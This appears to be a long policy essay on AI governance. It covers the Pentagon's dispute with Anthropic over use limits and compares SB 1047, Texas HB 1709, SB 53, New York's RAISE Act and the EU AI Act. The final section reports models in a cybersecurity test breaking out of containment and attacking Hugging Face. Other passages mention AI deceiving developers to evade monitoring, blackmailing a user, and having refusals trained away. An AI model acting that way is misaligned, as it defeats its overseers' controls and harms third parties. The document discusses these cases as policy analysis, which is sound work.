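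A customer's authorisation deserves more weight when the customer bears the risk, as a bank does when it authorises a test of its own network. The Pentagon cannot consent on behalf of the people it watches or fires at. Its authority determines who is accountable for the decision, which matters a great deal in a democracy, but does not make the result harmless.

Of the three, law is the best basis for a definition that everyone has to follow, because the people subject to it have some say in changing it. A usage policy is better understood as a statement of what one company is willing to supply. The company and its customers can fairly call a breach of it "misuse", but that label gives an outsider no reason to think the use is harmful.

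### Overruling a government or declining to help it

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made the case against Anthropic more carefully than Trump or Hegseth did. He said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A supplier also gains power as its customer comes to depend on it. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and a refusal by Anthropic during that time could do more damage than a refusal before the contract began.

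This argument is strong against a company that changes its terms after the military has come to rely on it, but Anthropic's two limits were in the terms from the start. The Pentagon worked under them for nearly two years and was the one that asked for a change. Anthropic also offered to keep supplying Claude during a handover.

A company's refusal to help is not a veto as long as the customer can go elsewhere, and the Pentagon could, as Hegseth said. Refusal would be more like a veto if every company with a comparable model turned down the same work, because a handful of executives could then settle a question that belongs to Congress. That could happen, since OpenAI said that several other laboratories generally shared its red lines, but the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI suggests that competition makes it unlikely.

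Elections do not entirely settle the matter in the government's favour either, because Congress is also elected and had not required AI companies to accept every lawful use. A company's right to refuse means little if the executive can punish it severely enough for refusing. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. The Pentagon's strongest claim is that it may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. It needs a much better reason to try to cut that supplier off from other customers, as Hegseth's post did.

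### Limits in the contract, around the model and inside it

If private firms should not overrule elected governments, legislation should set the limits on lawful use, and a supplier should not hide restrictions in a model it sells to the military. The model can still have safeguards. The Pentagon has its own reasons to want a system that reports uncertainty or refuses to act outside its assigned task, and it can specify and test for that behaviour.

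If a supplier may refuse to take part, it can state its refusal in a contract, but enforcing that refusal is harder. OpenAI decided to run the model itself and check how it was used. But a classifier that can detect a request to analyse an image can't determine whether a person will approve the strike that follows. Running the model also involves the company in classified work and gives it the power to interrupt that work, which the June memorandum is meant to remove.

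Training the model to refuse forbidden work would remove the need to watch the customer, but the model would often lack the facts to tell which work is forbidden. A request to match phone locations with names could be part of carrying out a warrant for one suspect or of searching an entire city. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency's suppliers to make the model usable. A similar mistaken refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

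In the September ruling, the majority treated Anthropic's ability to shape Claude through training as a reason to exclude the company, even though the limits in dispute were purely contractual. A supplier that trained the same limits into its model would also take on a legal risk, because it would give the Pentagon a stronger case under the 2018 law. Under the ruling, a company that wants to keep its government contracts is safest putting fewer limits in both its contracts and its models.

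Some limits could still work inside the model if both sides agreed on them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before approving it, and a delivered version does not change. A company could therefore supply a model for intelligence analysis that openly refuses to issue firing commands, and the Pentagon could confirm this before relying on it. Neither side could change that refusal during a mission. For surveillance, where a model can rarely distinguish justified searches from unjustified ones, inspectors with the security clearances that Anthropic's staff may lack could review the risk scores Claude already records, but they would have no power to switch anything off.

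## Laws on models, uses and developers: California's SB 1047 and what followed

Congress has passed neither a law settling the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic nor a general law on AI models. Some US states and the European Union have passed AI laws, and each legislature had to decide what would bring a company under its law. Model-based regulation attaches duties to models with certain properties, such as the amount of computing used to train them, while use-based regulation attaches duties to what people do with an AI system, such as choosing tenants or approving loans. California's legislature tried the model-based approach in 2024 and Texas legislators tried the use-based approach in 2025, but neither bill became law in its original form.

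### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model if training it both took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and cost more than $100 million in computing. If a training run takes 2 × 10^26 operations and costs $150 million, and the price of computing then halves, another company can repeat the run for $75 million and the bill would not cover its model. The cost condition kept the bill from extending to smaller companies as computing got cheaper, but the second model could be just as dangerous as the first.

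The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm on that scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human supervision and the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

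A developer's responsibility extended to harms that its model "materially enabled", so it had to plan for what other people might do with the model. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not count. This exclusion was an early legal version of the uplift test that Anthropic later used for jailbreaks.

| Stage | Developer's main duties under SB 1047 |
|---|---|
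| Before training | secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy |
| Before release | test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, take reasonable care over safeguards |
| Every year | review the protocol, hire an independent auditor (from 2026), send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance |
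| After a safety incident | tell the attorney general within 72 hours |

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill did not specify which safeguards to use, so a company could have chosen to filter its training data, run classifiers or restrict access. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could have compared its precautions with those of companies that made similarly powerful models.

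If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The bill also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

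Open-weight developers had the most to fear from SB 1047, which required them to test whether other people could modify their models into something dangerous, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. Someone who retrained a model became its legal developer only if the retraining cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, the bill's definition of a modified copy covered retraining that used less computing only if it also cost more than $10 million. That would exclude the few minutes of training that can remove a model's refusals, so it was probably a drafting mistake.

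### The governor's veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

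His best point is about small models. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 toxins in a few hours on an old laptop, would have been far below both thresholds. But that supports covering more models, which is in tension with his complaint that the bill already covered too many functions.

His point about deployment holds for some harms but not for those the bill named. If the worry is unfair hiring, it matters a great deal whether a model sorts job applications or suggests recipes. But a person seeking help with a pathogen would use an ordinary chatbot at home, which wouldn't count as a high-risk environment. The same model performs both the "basic functions" and the dangerous ones, so a developer can't test one without the other.

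Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He said that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing, but he wanted any such law to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

### Texas's HB 1709

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* classified an AI system as high-risk, regardless of the model's size, if it was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision". Such decisions had a material effect on a person's access to jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and several other services. A system was a substantial factor if it was likely to change the outcome and carried more weight than any other factor.

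The developer of an AI system had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination, and had to give its customers a report on the system's limits. A company that resold the system had to withdraw it if it broke the rules. The deployer, such as a bank, had to assess the system's impact every year and again within 90 days of a substantial change. It also had to tell people when an AI system might help decide their case. Someone harmed by a decision could appeal and ask for an explanation.

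*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses HB 1709 to argue that rules on use can be more burdensome than rules on models. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed similar bills. In the paper's main example, a small business that advertises a job on social media might have to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The same could be true if the business drafted the job description with a language model.

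The bill may not have covered this example. HB 1709 exempted small businesses, and a language model that tidies up a job description is unlikely to count for more than anything else in the hiring decision. The bill also defined a consumer as someone acting outside "a commercial or employment context", so a job applicant may not have qualified, although employment was on the list. But a large employer would have needed a lawyer to work this out, which supports the paper's broader complaint. Some companies would have avoided AI, and others would have let only senior managers decide where to use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect either response to slow the experiments through which a new technology becomes useful.

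### The case for rules on use

Supporters of use-based rules point out that harm becomes visible in use. A regulator can compare a bank's loan decisions for men and women, but nobody can find an unfair loan by inspecting a general-purpose model's weights. The bank also has facts the developer lacks, including who applied, what the system recommended and what happened afterwards.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, applies this reasoning to misuse. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he says a model's creator can't guarantee that it will be used harmlessly, just as the developer of a web browser or word processor can't. He argues that if the law held creators liable anyway, only companies with large legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. He would regulate AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but not the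 development of models.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, adds that the only way to make sure nobody misuses a model is to let nobody use it directly. The public would then get a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while a few organisations kept full access. This is a serious objection to a law that requires certainty, but SB 1047 required reasonable care, which a developer can take even if somebody later does harm with its model. Howard's fear of lawsuits is harder to dismiss, because a company can rarely be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable.

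The spread of open-weight models is another reason to regulate use. A legal duty on developers can do little once they no longer control the copies of their models, but regulators can still find a hospital that runs one and act against its licence, and its patients can still complain.

Rules on use also don't restrict research. Under HB 1709, the attorney general could not seek a penalty for a system that had no contact with customers. SB 1047's duties, by contrast, began before training, when a company may not know what its model will be able to do.

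The computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) objected to regulating capability with an analogy in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, and asked why AI should be different. One answer is that most legal systems restrict dangerous things, such as explosives and pathogens, before anyone misuses them. A requirement to test a model is also much milder than prison, so the analogy works better against a ban on capable models than against the duties in SB 1047.

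### The case for rules on models

Punishment cannot undo some harms, such as deaths in an epidemic that someone used a model to start, and the person responsible may have no money to compensate anyone. A rule that applies before release might prevent such harms. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can no longer act once the weights are published.

People who misuse models on purpose also ignore rules about use. A bank will hire a compliance officer to follow the regulations, but a duty to file an impact assessment will not deter someone willing to commit murder. Most serious misuse is already a crime, including identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. A new law against doing the same things with AI would add little unless it also applied to someone who could prevent them.

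Developers are also easier to supervise than deployers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies in the United States that develop the most advanced models, while an enormous number of businesses use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each spend 50,000 hours a year on testing and paperwork, and that 100,000 deployers each spend 40 hours on an impact assessment. The developers would spend 500,000 hours in total, and the deployers 4 million. A regulator could also read all ten developers' reports carefully, but could read only a sample of the deployers' 100,000 assessments.

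Another argument is that some risks come from the model rather than the user. If training has left a model inclined to deceive people, customers will seldom be able to detect the problem and may be deceived themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a law on use makes little sense when an AI system blackmails its user.

The arguments for regulating uses and for regulating models conflict less than they seem to, because each side has a different wrongdoer in mind. Rules on use work best against careless or unfair institutions that want to stay within the law. Rules on models work best against rare, severe misuse by people willing to break the law, as long as those people need a model from a developer the law can reach. Neither kind of rule stops a criminal who downloads a capable model from abroad.

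### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a different trigger, which they call entity-based regulation. The law would apply to a company based on its characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office, and it does not represent government policy.

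Their main objection to model-based laws is that training compute is an increasingly poor sign of danger. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that performs better when it has more computing time to answer a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. A threshold based on training does not count the computing a model uses to answer questions or the number of copies of a small model a company runs together.

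Even measuring training compute is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a run that failed and had to be restarted. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. Two states could set the same compute threshold, answer these questions differently, and disagree about whether their laws cover a particular model.

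A legislature could instead impose legal duties when a model is found to have dangerous capabilities, but a company could then avoid those duties by never looking for such capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse, especially while the public relies on developers to discover and report the risks.

Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A company may guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or an employee may sabotage its safety tests. The paper compares AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. By contrast, drug law can concentrate on the product, because what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory rarely makes that medicine more dangerous. The paper agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that it often isn't helpful to describe safety as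 a property of a model.

Four invented cases show how much the choice of trigger matters.

| Case | SB 1047 | HB 1709 | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A laboratory spends $3 billion a year and trains each model with 5 × 10^25 operations | not covered | only if its system is the main factor in a consequential decision | covered |
| B. A company spends $400 million a year, including $150 million on one training run of 2 × 10^26 operations | covered | only if its system is the main factor in a consequential decision | not covered |
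| C. A large bank scores loan applications with a small model it bought | not covered | covered | not covered |
| D. A criminal runs a downloaded model at home | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Company B poses a problem for the entity approach because it may have saved money by copying a richer company's model through distillation, and its product may be nearly as capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the most advanced ones, and that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, which is a downstream defence. They worry less that a company would split itself up to stay below the limit, because courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

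An entity trigger determines only who must act, so a legislature that adopted one would still have to define misuse in the duties it imposes.

### California and New York

A year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's duties depend on both the model and the developer, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

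SB 53's count of computing includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly addresses the complaint about o1. But it leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions, so laboratory A in the table would have no duties under SB 53 however capable its models became.

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Each new model needs a public report that lists its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

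The new law drops SB 1047's annual audits, its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company large enough to owe the main duties. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first harmful violation would have been above $10 million for every model covered by the main threshold. The new law therefore depends more on publicity than on fines. It makes a company's promises enforceable, but a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

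New York took a similar path. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with legislators, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

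The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the penalty cap at $1 million per violation, the same as California's. The more important difference from California's law is that New York gave broad powers to write and enforce rules to its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. This is close to the regulatory model Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, and it means New York's requirements could become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

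### The European Union's two tracks

The EU's AI Act regulates both models and uses. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, such as documenting the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less. The Act would cover Laboratory A.

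The Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign still have the duties and must show another way of complying. The safety chapter names four risks for every signatory to assess: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Act's rules on uses cover AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A bank that builds a loan-scoring system on a general-purpose model would need risk management, records and human oversight for that system, while the company that made the model would remain under the rules on models. The rules on uses have been postponed to December 2027 for the listed areas and August 2028 for regulated products, so the rules on models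 will have applied for more than two years before most of the rules on uses take effect. Only the Act's outright bans, including the recent ban on using AI to undress people in images, already restrict particular uses.

### Where misuse and intent enter the texts

| Text | How misuse enters | Whose intent matters |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | severe harm that a model causes or materially enables | nobody's, though the developer must take reasonable care |
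| HB 1709 (replaced) | discriminatory results, and a list of prohibited systems | nobody's for discrimination; the developer's or deployer's for some prohibitions, such as social scoring |
| Texas law of 2025 | a list of prohibited purposes | the developer's or deployer's |
| SB 53 | risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe | not the user's |
| RAISE Act | much the same as SB 53 | not the user's |
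| EU model track | foreseeable harm on a large scale, including from deliberate misuse | not the user's |
| EU use track | foreseeable use outside the intended purpose | not the user's, but the purpose the provider states matters |

The laws aimed at advanced models all define the risks they cover by the size of the harm rather than the user's intent, because their main duties apply before release. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack with 40 victims would be misuse by any ordinary standard, but SB 53 does not require developers to manage that kind of risk.

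SB 53 also specifies how the model must contribute to the harm. Expert-level help is enough for weapons of mass destruction, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, sometimes after only two minutes of review. A lawyer could argue that this was meaningful supervision, so a similar campaign might fall outside the definition however much damage it did. SB 1047 would have covered a model that merely gave precise instructions for a cyberattack, but only if the target was critical infrastructure.

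SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Lawful federal mass surveillance of the kind that Amodei opposed would therefore not count, even if it caused catastrophic harm.

Texas lawmakers changed their minds about intent within a few months. HB 1709 was a bill about the use of AI, but it would also have banned any AI system "capable of producing" unlawful sexual images of children or unlawful deepfakes. Read literally, that covers nearly every general image model, since determined users can usually get past its safeguards.

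The replacement, HB 149, dates from 14 March 2025 and became law that June, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, bans developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing such images. An app sold only for making illegal deepfakes would breach the ban, but Grok would not, because xAI could point to Grok's other uses. A defendant is also not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way. For discrimination, the state must now prove intent, and unequal results alone are not enough.

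The first version would have punished a careful developer for an ability it could not fully remove, while the second excuses a careless one if its product has more than one purpose. The European ban on AI that undresses people in images avoids both mistakes because it depends on whether the images were a foreseeable result and whether the provider had adequate safeguards. What the developer could foresee and prevent is a much better test for general-purpose models than what it intended, because hardly any company builds such a model to do harm.

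### The federal position and the proposals of autumn 2026

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not enacted a national standard. SB 53 includes provisions in case it does. The law does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard.

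The executive order of 2 June 2026 added voluntary federal testing of advanced models. A company that takes part may learn about a weakness before criminals do, and the government gets an early look at upcoming models. But the scheme cannot compel developers to take part, and offering tests does not define misuse. Ten days after the order, when officials decided that Fable 5 was too dangerous, they used export controls instead. The federal government can therefore offer voluntary testing or take the drastic step of export controls, but it has no ordinary legal duty for developers in between.

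In October, two proposals in the magazine Tech Policy Press took opposite approaches to filling this gap. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, argue that the law cannot regulate AI itself and should set precise limits for each use. They built DBOT, a group of AI agents that values companies in the style of a well-known finance professor. When DBOT values the same company repeatedly, its answers vary, with about two-thirds falling within roughly 7% of the average. The professor gives the same answer each time. Such variation might be welcome in house design but not in financial advice, so they would require financial services to disclose it. An AI companion might need age checks and a way to detect users at risk.

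This is good evidence for regulating reliability by use. It is less relevant to misuse, since a fraudster does not care whether his messages vary. Dhar and Sedoc also write that frontier companies have no compliance departments because they have no regulations to comply with. That was no longer true in October 2026, when both SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were in force.

*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) calls for oversight to begin before release, with scientifically based protocols for AI research. Its main example is the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, which came from a test at OpenAI in which models were supposed to solve a set of cybersecurity problems. The models searched for the answers online, broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face's systems. MacCarthy and Beier blame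 weak containment and a lack of monitoring. They doubt that companies will slow down on their own, because each fears that a competitor would gain a permanent lead.

Nobody misused a model in that test, if misuse means using it to cause harm. There was no customer, so a law on use would have had nothing to restrict. A safety check at release would have come too late. The case also weakens the claim that rules should exempt research because it harms nobody outside the laboratory.

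SB 53 deals with part of this problem. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and regularly send the state a summary. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a break-in that harms only computers would usually have to cause $1 billion in damage before the developer had to report it. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also trigger a report, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold, requiring a report within 72 hours if a covered model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred.
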